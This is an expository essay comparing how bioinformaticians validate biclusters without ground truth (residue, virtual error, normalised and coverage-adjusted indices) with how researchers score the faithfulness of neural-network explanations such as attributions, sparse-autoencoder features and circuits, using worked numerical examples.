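# Checking explanations of neural networks without ground truth: lessons from the validation of biclusters

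## Biclusters, explanations and the missing answer key

Biclustering methods search a table of numbers for subsets of rows and columns that together follow a common pattern. Their main use is in biology, on gene expression data, where each row stands for a gene, each column for an experimental condition, and each entry for how active that gene was under that condition. John Hartigan introduced the idea in 1972, and it became popular after Yizong Cheng and George Church applied it to gene expression in 2000.

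On real data nobody knows which groups are the true ones. Without a known correct answer, or ground truth, bioinformaticians have had to find other ways of telling a good bicluster from a bad one. Researchers who try to explain neural networks have a similar problem. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often billions of them, and nobody has a list of the steps by which it reaches an output. Several methods produce explanations of such networks, but there is seldom a known correct explanation to compare them with. Some of the checks used on biclusters might also work on these explanations.

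### A group that clustering misses

Here is an invented table of five genes under five conditions.

| Gene | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Condition 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2** | 9 | **5** | 1 | **3** |
| B | **4** | 1 | **7** | 8 | **5** |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| D | **1** | 3 | **4** | 9 | **2** |
| E | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Under conditions 1, 3 and 5, genes A, B and D rise and fall together. B stays two units above A, and D stays one unit below A. This pattern does not hold under conditions 2 and 4. The three genes and three conditions form a bicluster, which *Biclustering data analysis* (Castanho, Aidos and Madeira, 2024) defines as a subset of the rows and a subset of the columns of a data matrix.

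The analyst chooses which kind of pattern to accept, and this choice is called the coherence model. In an additive (or shifting) bicluster, each entry is the sum of a constant, a term for its gene and a term for its condition: b_ij = μ + α_i + β_j. The bold block fits this exactly, with 0, 2 and −1 as the gene terms, 2, 5 and 3 as the condition terms, and a constant of zero. In a multiplicative (or scaling) bicluster, each entry is the product of such terms. In a constant bicluster, every entry is equal, so an analyst who wanted constant biclusters would reject the bold block. In an order-preserving bicluster, the conditions only need to rank in the same order for every gene.

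Ordinary clustering misses this group because it compares whole rows. The correlation between A and B is exactly 1 over conditions 1, 3 and 5, but −0.72 over all five conditions, because the two genes diverge in conditions 2 and 4. Clustering these genes by correlation into two groups puts A with C and E, and B with D.

Pontes, Giráldez and Aguilar-Ruiz (2015), in *Biclustering on expression data*, write that the main drawback of clustering such data is that a gene may matter only for a subset of the samples. They add that clustering forces each gene into exactly one group, although a gene can take part in several biological processes. Biclusters avoid that restriction too, because they may overlap. Horta and Campello, in *Similarity Measures for Comparing Biclusterings*, also want an algorithm to be able to leave genes out, since some genes probably take no part in any process under the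 monitored conditions.

This freedom makes the search very large. Even the little table contains 676 candidate biclusters with at least two genes and two conditions. In *Stability and Performances in Biclustering Algorithms*, Filippone, Masulli and Rovetta used a yeast data set of 2,879 genes under 17 conditions, where the number of possible gene subsets has 867 digits. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Most algorithms therefore take shortcuts and do not guarantee the best answer. They also differ widely in how many biclusters they return. As Castanho and colleagues note, FABIA keeps the number below the number of rows, while BicPAM can return orders of magnitude more biclusters than the matrix has rows or columns. An analyst who runs both has a great many candidates and no answer key to check them against.

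### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are", where a careless reader might have expected "is". We can try to explain this in at least three ways.

A feature attribution gives each input feature, in this case each word, a number for its influence on one output. A simple method, occlusion, blanks out one word at a time and records the change in the output. In an invented example, blanking out "keys" lowers the probability of "are" from 0.8 to 0.3, so "keys" scores 0.5. Blanking out "cabinet" raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.85, so "cabinet" scores −0.05. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) lists fourteen ways of scoring feature importance, from the coefficients of a linear model to Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

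The second kind looks inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite those activations as a few active features out of many. "Feature" now means something internal, no longer a piece of the input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a vector of feature strengths z, and a decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

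‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

on average over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of too many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them. Afterwards a researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label. For the sentence about the keys, the explanation might be a feature labelled "plural subject".

Language identity is an example from the survey. Some researchers use features to tell apart the model's representations of different languages, some edit activations to make a model answer in a chosen language, and others remove language-related components so that a search engine can match texts across languages. A feature can be useful for one of these purposes even if the model doesn't rely on it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about sentiment: a feature may predict it, help to steer it,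 or carry the model's decision about it, and each claim needs a different test.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour. In the example, a circuit might consist of one component that detects the plural subject, another that carries this information past "cabinet" to the end of the phrase, and a third that raises the probability of "are". Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim than listing features because it also specifies which part depends on which, and these dependencies could be wrong even if the parts are right.

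All three can be more or less faithful, that is, accurate about what the model does. Faithfulness is hard to measure because, as Gan and colleagues put it, true interpretations are rarely observable. For sparse autoencoders, researchers can compare the features found with the true ones exactly in artificial studies, where they generated the data from a known set of features. With a real language model, they have to test the label they gave to each feature. Plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

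### How bioinformatics checks a bicluster

Castanho and colleagues divide the evaluation of biclusters into external, internal, statistical and problem-specific measures. They add visualisation as a fifth approach, but note that it does not assign a value to a bicluster.

External measures compare a result with a reference answer. Suppose the bold block is the true bicluster, and an algorithm returns genes A, B and C under conditions 1, 3 and 5. The two blocks share six cells and together cover twelve, so their Jaccard index (shared cells divided by all cells covered) is 0.5. This score is easy to interpret, but it requires a reference, which in practice mostly means using artificial data with a planted answer. External measures can also fail when a reference is available. Horta and Campello examined fourteen of them and found that most gave the same score when a wholly spurious bicluster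 in the result grew larger.

Internal indices need no reference and use only the data matrix and the result, for example by measuring how far the entries stray from an additive pattern. They require an assumption about the coherence model, which Horta and Campello consider stringent because it is an open question which patterns a biological process produces. Distances are also harder to use than in ordinary clustering, where all clusters lie in the same space and one can check whether each is compact and far from the others. Biclusters may overlap and use different columns, and Tiwari, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *NVE* that the distance between groups of rows is then a poor indicator of whether the submatrices are meaningful.

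Measures of statistical significance test whether a bicluster stands out from random, noisy data. They are needed because a perfect pattern can arise by chance, especially in a small bicluster. In the table above, genes C and E differ by exactly one unit under conditions 1 and 2 (7 and 5 against 8 and 6), which is a perfect additive pattern but an accidental one. An internal index for additive patterns would give this block of four cells the same perfect score as the bold block of nine.

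Problem-specific evaluation uses knowledge from outside the matrix. For gene expression, this usually means a database such as the Gene Ontology, which records known gene functions. The analyst tests whether the genes in a bicluster share a function more often than a random set of genes would, and obtains a p-value. This is probably the most persuasive check for a biologist, since the evidence is independent of the expression values. However, as Castanho and colleagues mention, it ignores the conditions. If the algorithm had returned genes A, B and D under conditions 2 and 4, where they have nothing in common, the p-value would have been the same.

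Other authors use slightly different classifications. Horta and Campello also count four approaches, but one of theirs is judgement by human experts, and they include significance only as biological significance, through annotations. Tiwari and colleagues keep the five-part list and warn against treating its parts as interchangeable objectives.

Stability is how far a result stays the same when the data, the random seed or the settings vary. One common way to measure it is to resample the data and run the algorithm again. The 2024 survey has no separate heading for stability, but it does describe some "ensemble" methods that run one algorithm on different parts of the matrix and combine the results. These methods use repetition to find biclusters rather than to judge them. *Stability-based validation of bicluster solutions* (Lee, Lee and Jun, 2011) does use stability as a check, and Filippone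 and colleagues measured it by adding noise to the yeast data. In their comparison, the more stable of two algorithms found the less coherent biclusters, so even a very repeatable result may be poor.

### Setting the two side by side

The comparison between the fields rests on the following correspondence. It is an analogy, and only parts of it have support in published work.

| In biclustering | In explaining a network |
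|---|---|
| The data matrix | The trained model, with the inputs on which it runs |
| The biclustering algorithm | The explanation method |
| A bicluster | An attribution, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a circuit |
| The coherence model | The permitted form of explanation and the measure of fit |
| The real groups | The network's real mechanism |

The match is closest for sparse autoencoders. One can arrange a model's activations as a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each position in the activation vector. A feature that is active on only a few inputs then selects some of the rows, much as a bicluster does. The mathematics is similar as well. Castanho and colleagues describe "plaid" models of overlapping biclusters, in which each entry of the matrix is a sum of contributions from the biclusters that cover it:

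a_ij = Σ_t θ_ijt ρ_it κ_jt

Here ρ_it is 1 if row i belongs to bicluster t and 0 otherwise, κ_jt is defined the same way for column j, and θ_ijt is the size of the bicluster's contribution. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds each entry as a sum, in which feature t contributes z_it D_jt (plus the fixed offset b_j). But D_jt can be any number, so a feature is a weighted direction across all the columns instead of a subset of them. Attributions and circuits are less like biclusters, since neither is a block in a matrix. The likeness is mainly that they too are the output of a search and there is no answer key to check them against.

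The row about coherence models may look forced, but I think it is the one with the most practical weight.

*The Dead Salmons* describes an explanation as the answer to a task with three parts: the questions the explanation should answer about the model, the forms it may take, and how its errors are measured. On this view, a network has no single correct explanation until someone has chosen all three. Likewise, an analyst who has not chosen between additive and constant patterns has no single correct set of biclusters to look for.

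Some published work already links explanations to clustering. Gan and colleagues applied one stability procedure to feature-importance scores and to ordinary clusterings, though not to biclusterings. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) builds explanations from biclusters. Its method divides a table of users and items into blocks, then deletes one block at a time and retrains the recommender to see how much that block mattered. The blocks were denser than random ones and accounted for more of the variance in the ratings. The explanation scores still depended on how finely the method had divided the table, so good biclusters did not guarantee stable explanations.

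Researchers can change any input or internal component of a network and observe the effect on the output, whereas an expression matrix is a record of measurements already made. This difference affects how well a check carries over between the fields. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this full access to the network as an advantage that interpretability has over other sciences.

The other difference is that an explanation is usually about one fixed model, while a biologist usually treats the matrix as a sample and wants to learn about the population it came from. Some questions about explanations also concern a population. *Null importance* (2026), for example, classifies interpretability methods by what an importance of zero means in a population, and for such questions the data are a sample, as the matrix is for the biologist.

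## Scoring a bicluster from the data matrix alone

An analyst can score new biclusters immediately with an internal index. The best-known index for gene expression is the mean squared residue, which Cheng and Church introduced with their biclustering algorithm in 2000. It measures how far a block of numbers deviates from an additive pattern.

### Two scores for the same six numbers

For a bicluster with gene set I and condition set J, the mean squared residue is

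MSR = (1 / |I||J|) Σ_{i∈I, j∈J} (a_ij − a_iJ − a_Ij + a_IJ)²

where a_ij is an entry, a_iJ is the mean of its row, a_Ij is the mean of its column and a_IJ is the mean of the whole block. All the means come from inside the bicluster. In a perfect additive bicluster they predict every entry exactly, so the residue is 0, as it is for the bold block in the table of five genes. A larger residue means a worse fit.

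Suppose two genes have the values (1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 8) under three conditions, so the second is always twice as active as the first, with no noise. The row means are 7/3 and 14/3, the column means are 1.5, 3 and 6, and the overall mean is 3.5. The residue of the first entry is 1 − 7/3 − 1.5 + 3.5 = 2/3. The other two residues in that row are 1/6 and −5/6, and the second gene has the same three residues with the signs reversed. The average of the six squared residues is about 0.39.

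*Quality Measures for Gene Expression Biclusters* (Pontes, Giráldez and Aguilar-Ruiz, 2015) cites a proof that the residue of any perfect scaling pattern equals the variance of the gene factors multiplied by the variance of the condition factors. In the example, the gene factors 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.25, the condition factors 1, 2 and 4 have a variance of 1.56, and the product is 0.39. Genes that follow such a pattern therefore score worse when they respond more strongly to the conditions.

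*An effective measure for assessing the quality of biclusters* (Divina, Pontes and colleagues, 2012) reports a bicluster in human B-cell data whose genes visibly rise and fall together, but by different amounts. Its residue was 3,470, above the maximum of 1,200 that Cheng and Church had set for that data set, so an analyst who kept to their threshold would have rejected it.

Their alternative, the virtual error, compares shapes instead of values. One first averages the genes under each condition, which gives a "virtual pattern" ρ. Then one standardises every gene, and the virtual pattern too, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The virtual error is the average distance that remains:

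VE = (1 / |I||J|) Σ_{i∈I, j∈J} |b̂_ij − ρ̂_j|

The hats mark standardised values. For the two genes above, the virtual pattern is (1.5, 3, 6). After standardisation, both genes and the virtual pattern become (−1.07, −0.27, 1.34), so the virtual error is 0.

The same six numbers are thus a perfect bicluster by the virtual error and an imperfect one by the residue. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the residue is 0 only for a perfect additive pattern, while the virtual error is also 0 for a perfect scaling pattern.

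Another remedy is to change the data and keep the index, as Cho and Dhillon (2007) propose in *Effect of Data Transformation on Residue*. Logarithms to base 2, for example, turn the two genes into (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3), which have a residue of 0. But they also raise the residue of the bold block from 0 to 0.04, because its pattern was already additive. Transforming the data still requires an assumption about the pattern, but the assumption is easier to overlook because it is made before the scoring.

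Real genes may shift and scale at once. Suppose three genes have the values (1, 7, 3), (2, 9, 6) and (3, 11, 9). Each value is the gene's own level (1, 2 or 3) multiplied by one number, with a second number added, and both numbers depend only on the condition. There is no noise here either, but the residue is 0.44 and the virtual error is 0.15. The transposed virtual error, which swaps the roles of genes and conditions and so standardises columns instead of rows, is 0.

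Pontes and colleagues tested twelve indices on patterns like these. For each of a shifting, a scaling and a combined pattern, they made an artificial bicluster of 12 genes and 7 conditions and added random errors at 200 levels, with 100 noisy copies at each level. On the scaling pattern, the residue scored many of the noisier copies better than the perfect original. Only three of the twelve indices worked on the combined pattern. One of these, an average of rank correlations, gave its best possible score to every shifting bicluster whose errors spanned less than 4 units, so it could not detect noise below that level.

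The transposed virtual error was the only index that reached its optimum without scatter on all three patterns. The same researchers had designed this index, and the test contained the patterns it was designed for. The experiment shows that the index works on those patterns, but not which pattern a biologist should look for. *Biclustering fMRI time series* points out that no single index captures every type of pattern that counts as a bicluster.

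### Why tiny biclusters score so well

A bicluster with a single gene always has a residue of 0. Each column then contains one number, so the column mean a_Ij equals the entry a_ij, and the overall mean a_IJ equals the row mean a_iJ. The four terms of the residue therefore cancel, whatever the data. A bicluster with a single condition has a residue of 0 for the same reason. The virtual error of a single gene is also 0, since the virtual pattern is the gene itself. An analyst who looked only for the lowest score could therefore end up with a single row of the matrix.

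Divina and colleagues note that genes that stay flat across all the conditions also have a residue of 0. They suggest checking the bicluster's size and the variance of its genes alongside the residue to exclude such trivial cases.

The virtual error can be misleadingly small when a bicluster has only two columns. Any gene that rises from one condition to the other becomes (−1, 1) after standardisation, however steep the rise. The genes (1, 2) and (3, 100) therefore have a virtual error of 0, although their residue is 576. Tiwari and colleagues tested a case with few columns and found that the virtual error becomes artificially small. They suggest a minimum bicluster size, especially a minimum number of columns.

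A milder form of the problem affects the residue at every size. Di Iorio, Chiaromonte and Cremona (2019), in *On the bias of H-scores for comparing biclusters*, took an additive bicluster with random noise and calculated the average residue (also called the H-score) of its parts. Increasing the number of genes from n to n + 1 multiplies that average by n²/(n² − 1), and the same formula holds for conditions. In their simulations, the average was 0.42 for parts with two genes and 0.84 for parts with 200, at the same level of noise.

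For additive patterns with noise, the expected residue has been proved to rise as a bicluster grows, because the row and column means absorb a larger share of the noise in a small block than in a large one. With n genes, p conditions and independent noise of variance σ², the expected residue is σ²(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/p), which is a quarter of σ² for a two-by-two block and nearly all of σ² for a large one. Divina and colleagues had written the opposite, that the residue tends to fall as a bicluster grows.

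This bias is easy to correct. When Di Iorio and colleagues compare biclusters of different sizes, they in effect divide each residue by (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/p). They recommend the same adjustment for the thresholds inside algorithms. The corrected score for a single gene is 0/0, which is undefined, and this is more sensible than a perfect score. *funBIalign* (2023), a method for finding recurring shapes in curves, uses a size-adjusted residue for the same reason.

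However, the correction is for an average block, whereas an algorithm searches a very large number of candidates and keeps the best. Small blocks offer many more chances of a lucky fit. *Multi-species integrative biclustering* instead accounts for size by comparing each set of scores with a randomised background made for that particular biclustering. Size also matters for explanations of networks, but faithfulness scores can favour large circuits rather than small ones, because the whole network, counted as its own circuit, reproduces its outputs perfectly.

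Residues are also hard to compare across data sets, or across differently prepared versions of one data set. Lee, Lee and Jun (2009) point out in *Validation Measures of Bicluster Solutions* that multiplying every entry by 0.1 cuts the residue by 99% without changing any bicluster.

### Comparing a bicluster with its neighbours

Lee and colleagues proposed an index that deals with the units and also with duplicated biclusters. They merge each bicluster with each of the others, taking all the genes that belong to either and all the conditions that belong to either. If two biclusters are really different, the merged block should be much less coherent than its parts. The normalised squared residue is

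NSR = Σ_k MSR(B_k) / Σ_k min_{l≠k} MSR(B_k ⊕ B_l)

where B_k ⊕ B_l is the merged block. The minimum picks out the most compatible partner for each bicluster. Low values are good, and a value near 1 means that merging would do hardly any harm. Multiplying the data by a constant changes the top and the bottom equally, so the units no longer matter.

In their example, an artificial matrix contains one block of similar values. One solution returns the block whole, and another returns it as two biclusters. The average residues are 0.093 and 0.094, which gives no reason to choose between them. The normalised squared residue of the split solution is 0.99, so its two parts belong together. (The solution with one bicluster has no such score, because there is nothing to merge it with.)

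Tiwari and colleagues kept this construction and put the virtual error in place of the residue:

NVE = Σ_k VE(B_k) / Σ_k min_{l≠k} VE(B_k ⊕ B_l)

They call it the normalised virtual error. One can also compute the ratio for each bicluster separately to see which ones are redundant.

A bicluster that differs from the others is not necessarily real. In the table of five genes, merging the accidental block (genes C and E under conditions 1 and 2) with the bold block gives five genes under four conditions, with a residue of 5.1. Both blocks have a residue of 0, so the normalised squared residue of the pair is 0, the best possible value. The normalised virtual error is also 0.

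A further addition concerns size. Tiwari and colleagues divide the normalised virtual error by the square root of the coverage, which is the share of the matrix's cells that lie in at least one bicluster:

NVE_cov = NVE / √(coverage + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Cells that lie in several biclusters count once, so an algorithm cannot raise its coverage by returning the same block repeatedly. The score is multiplied by 10 for a solution that covers 1% of the matrix and by 2 for one that covers 25%.

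Tiwari and colleagues scored some planted biclusters without running a biclustering algorithm, to see how these indices behave when the answer is known. Lower values are better in every column except coverage.

| Planted biclusters | Average residue | Average virtual error | NSR | NVE | NVE_cov | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.037 | 0.259 | 0.729 | 12.6% |
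| Scaling | 1.490 | 0.156 | 0.244 | 0.223 | 0.629 | 12.6% |
| Four copies of one pattern | 0.096 | 0.234 | 1.037 | 1.097 | 3.213 | 11.7% |
| Eight noisier blocks | 0.204 | 0.350 | 0.135 | 0.471 | 1.631 | 8.3% |
| Three tiny, clean blocks | 0.052 | 0.233 | 0.019 | 0.272 | 2.716 | 1.0% |

The scaling biclusters have a residue seventeen times that of the additive ones, but almost the same virtual error. Merging does not remove the difference, because the normalised squared residue is still calculated from residues. The four copies have acceptable residues and virtual errors, but both normalised indices rise above 1. This seems fair, because the copies share their columns and differ only by a shift for each row, so under an additive model they could be treated as one large bicluster.

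In the last two rows, the tiny blocks have the better normalised virtual error, but the coverage penalty reverses the order. Each set is the complete correct answer for its own matrix, so the tiny blocks rank lower only because the true groups in their matrix are small. The penalty is reasonable for an analyst who wants an overview of the whole matrix, but it could mislead one who is looking for a few genes that respond to a rare condition.

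Orme, Rodosthenous and Evangelou (2025), in *Multi-view biclustering via non-negative matrix tri-factorisation*, took another route and adapted the silhouette score, a standard index for ordinary clusters. For a gene i in bicluster k, let a_i be its average distance to the other genes in the bicluster, and b_i its average distance to the genes of the nearest other bicluster. Its silhouette is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

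The "bisilhouette" uses only the columns of bicluster k for these distances. It averages s_i over the genes in each bicluster to get that bicluster's score, then averages the nonzero scores. The result lies between −1 and 1, and here higher is better.

This index also has a coherence model, which depends on the choice of distance. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the ideal is a bicluster whose genes have identical values under each condition. Suppose gene B in the bold block were 100 units higher under every condition. The additive pattern would still be perfect and the residue still 0, but with C and E as the rival group, the average silhouette of A, B and D would fall from 0.57 to −0.61. Orme and colleagues treat cases with so few groups separately, so these figures illustrate only the central step. For three of their four real data sets they used cosine distance, which depends on the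 direction of a row and ignores its length, so the genes (1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 8) are at distance 0.

Orme and colleagues checked the bisilhouette against the F-score, an external measure of agreement with known groups. On artificial data, the same method did best on both scores in every scenario of the main experiments, and the two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.944. The planted blocks in these data had roughly constant values, which suits a distance-based index. On A549, a real single-cell data set, they varied one setting of their own algorithm and found a correlation of 0.722 between the bisilhouette and the F-score. The ordinary silhouette, which uses all the columns, had a correlation of −0.08 with the F-score, so restricting the columns helped.

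Because the bisilhouette is an average, deleting every bicluster except the strongest raises it. Orme and colleagues suspect that this weakness is why it worked poorly for tuning a stability threshold.

### One experiment, three winners

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the indices usually agree on which result is best, since the choice of index would matter little if they did. They built ten matrices of 300 rows and 40 columns, each with biclusters planted in random noise. Some had simple additive blocks, and others had scaling patterns, overlaps, copies, very thin blocks or increasing noise.

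Three algorithms searched each matrix for biclusters. Cheng and Church's algorithm looks for blocks with a low residue. Large Average Submatrices (LAS) looks for blocks with an unusually high average value. Spectral biclustering decomposes the matrix and groups rows and columns together. Every algorithm received the correct number of biclusters in advance, so a poor guess at that number could not affect the comparison.

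| Index | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|
| Average residue | Cheng and Church, on 5 of 10 matrices |
| Average virtual error | LAS, on 8 of 10 |
| NVE | LAS, on 8 of 10 |
| NVE_cov | Spectral, on 8 of 10 |

Each of the three algorithms could therefore be called the best. LAS tends to return small, clean blocks, which score well even though it does not search for a low virtual error. On the matrix with three tiny planted blocks, its biclusters covered 0.27% of the cells and came first on every index except the coverage-adjusted one.

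The matrix with scaling patterns shows that the coverage-adjusted score has problems of its own. LAS had the best normalised virtual error there, 0.428, and covered 8.3% of the matrix. Spectral covered 69.3% and had the best adjusted score, 1.141. The planted biclusters cover only 12.6% of that matrix, so more than half of all the cells must have been background that Spectral wrongly included. Undoing the adjustment gives Spectral a normalised virtual error of about 0.95, so its biclusters were hardly more coherent than their mergers. The adjusted score still ranked Spectral above LAS, whose coverage was much closer to that of the planted biclusters.

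Tiwari and colleagues then turned to real yeast data, where nobody knows the correct number of biclusters. They asked each algorithm for 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 biclusters and noted which number gave the best value of each index. In one case, they ran Cheng and Church's algorithm on measurements of the yeast cell cycle. The residue was lowest with 15 biclusters, the virtual error and normalised virtual error were lowest with 5, and the coverage-adjusted version was lowest with 8.

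On another cell-cycle data set, the choice of index also changed which algorithm came out best. Cheng and Church's algorithm with 15 biclusters scored best on the residue, LAS with 15 on the virtual error, and Spectral with 3 on the coverage-adjusted score.

Agreement between the indices can mislead too. On a heat-shock data set, LAS returned biclusters that covered about 0.21% of the matrix, and all four indices fell to zero, their best possible value. The coverage penalty had no effect, because zero divided by a small number is zero.

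### Choosing an index and reporting it

The yeast results are a good reason to choose the coherence model before running any analysis. An analyst who computes four indices and then chooses among them could defend 5, 8 or 15 biclusters from the same data. If the biological question is whether genes rise and fall in proportion, the virtual error is a suitable index and the residue is not. If every gene has to change by the same amount, the residue is the better choice, because the virtual error can be 0 even when the amounts differ.

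Biological annotations give some help with this choice. Pontes and colleagues scored 400 biclusters from four real data sets and measured how closely each index was associated with Gene Ontology results. The transposed virtual error was among the five most closely associated indices, but the residue and the ordinary virtual error were not. This evidence is modest, because their measure of association, mutual information, does not show whether better scores go with better or worse annotations. Also, only 89 of the 400 biclusters had any significant annotation, and all of them came from a single algorithm.

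Other indices are still worth reporting next to the chosen one, because each can reveal a different fault. For a solution like the four copies in the table, a low virtual error together with a normalised virtual error near 1 indicates that the biclusters are clean but redundant. Each bicluster's score should be reported with its number of genes and conditions, and the score of the whole solution with its coverage. With those figures, a reader of the heat-shock result would see that the zeros came from almost no data. This takes very little space. The data files for Cheng and Church's *Biclustering of Expression Data* list the number of rows, the number of columns and the score for each of 100 yeast and 100 human biclusters.

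A fair comparison between algorithms uses an index that played no part in the search and suits the pattern in question. Pontes and colleagues' survey describes, for example, how Cheng and Church's algorithm starts from the whole matrix, removes rows and columns until the residue is below a set threshold, and then adds back any that fit. A low residue at the end shows that the procedure worked as intended, but it is little evidence that the groups are real.

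Orme and colleagues tuned their algorithm in three ways, one of which used only the bisilhouette. That version had the best bisilhouette of the three, but it agreed least with the known groups on all four real data sets.

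## Scoring an explanation against the model's own outputs

Most faithfulness scores for explanations of neural networks need only the model and the explanation, just as a bicluster index needs only the data matrix and the result. The usual procedure is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, or keep only those parts, and run the model again. The score is good if the output changes in the way the explanation implies.

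These scores use more evidence than a bicluster index does, because they come from running the model on altered inputs. But two such scores can still differ on the same explanation, just as the residue and the virtual error can differ on the same six numbers.

### Two true statements about a smoke alarm

Suppose an alarm has two interchangeable smoke detectors and a booster that doubles the volume. Its loudness is

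s = max(x₁, x₂) · (0.5 + 0.5x₃)

where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of the two detectors, and x₃ is 1 if the booster is on. At the moment everything is on, so x = (1, 1, 1) and s = 1. One person explains the noise by pointing to the first detector, and another points to the booster.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, introduced two scores that we can apply here. Both are for explanations that select a set of features R without giving them numbers. Sufficiency is the output lost when only the selected features remain:

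SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x_R)

Comprehensiveness is the output lost when the selected features are missing and everything else remains:

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x_∖R)

For a language model, s is usually the probability of the original prediction, and removing a feature means deleting a word. In the alarm, it means setting the feature to 0.

| Selected features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
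|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.5 | 0 |
| Booster | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

The first detector alone produces half the noise and the booster alone produces none, so the detector has the better sufficiency. Removing the booster halves the noise, but removing the first detector changes nothing because the second one takes over, so the booster has the better comprehensiveness. The two scores rank the explanations in opposite orders, although neither person is wrong, since the detector can set off the alarm by itself and the alarm would be quieter without the booster.

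Another problem, shown in the last row, is that selecting all three features gives the best possible value on both scores but explains nothing. These scores unfairly favor large explanations, just as the residue unfairly favors tiny biclusters.

Other comparisons also have to allow for size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that pick out single words with ones that pick out longer phrases, and adjusts the number of items so that each type removes the same number of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deals with attribution methods whose values are distributed differently, so removing features in proportion to those values destroys more information for some methods than for others. It corrects the faithfulness scores for the expected loss of information,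 much as the size-adjusted residue corrects for the number of genes and conditions.

### A version of infidelity for every method

An attribution gives each feature a number, so one can also check the numbers themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity for this purpose:

INFD(φ) = E_I[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the amount subtracted from each feature, and E_I is an average over the changes the researcher chose to try. φᵀI is the fall in output that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. An infidelity of 0 means that the predictions are right for all of these changes.

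In the alarm example, removing a feature lowers its value by 1, so the predicted fall in the output is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives the attributions (0, 0, 0.5). Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible orders of switching the features on, give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

| Attributions | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing all three together |
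|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.083 | 0 |

The same score can therefore rank attributions in the opposite order if the researcher changes the input differently. No attribution gets 0 in both columns. Only (0, 0, 0.5) gets 0 in the first, and its values add up to 0.5, while removing everything lowers the output by 1. Knowing the alarm's formula would not help, because three numbers added together cannot describe two detectors that can substitute for each other.

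The pattern in the table holds generally. Yeh and colleagues proved that occlusion minimises infidelity when the changes remove one feature at a time, and that Shapley values minimise it for a particular weighting of all possible subsets of features. The gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to each feature, minimises it when the changes affect one feature at a time and shrink towards zero. They see this as a merit because it brings many methods into one framework and lets researchers design new explanations by choosing new changes.

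Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, are less favourable to scores that measure how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs for artificially altered inputs. For any such score, one can define an explanation method that optimises it and therefore ranks first. They argue that such a score expresses a preference for one kind of explanation and does not evaluate it independently. The same problem arises when a biclustering algorithm searches for a low residue and is then judged by it. The remedy in both cases is a different score, which here means one that alters the inputs differently from the explanation method.

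### What each score takes for granted

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain these reversals by writing the scores in a common form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν}[ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, and ν, ℓ and A are choices. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs ω to compare with the original. The rule ℓ determines what counts as a good response by the model. The operation A determines how to combine the responses into one number.

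They rewrote eight existing scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. This table lists six of them.

| Score | Comparisons | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A chosen range of changes to the input | The output falls by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, replaced by baseline values | The output falls more when the removed attributions add up to more | Correlation |
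| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | The output falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The top features disturbed, a few more at each step | The output falls | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Random noise added to the top features | The output changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The output stays high | One comparison |

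Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve use the same criterion for a good response and differ only in the comparisons they make. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use different criteria, because only infidelity depends on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying the occlusion attributions for the alarm by 10, to get (0, 0, 5), would raise their infidelity for single removals from 0 to 6.75 but leave the correlation perfect.

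This is very close to the difference between the residue and the virtual error. Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss biclustering, but their three choices also describe its indices. The residue compares each entry with the value predicted from its row and column means, counts a small squared difference as good, and takes the mean. The virtual error standardises the genes first, so it ignores differences in size, as the correlation does. The rule for a good response thus corresponds to the coherence model, but it expresses the explanation's claim about the model, whereas a coherence model describes a pattern in the data.

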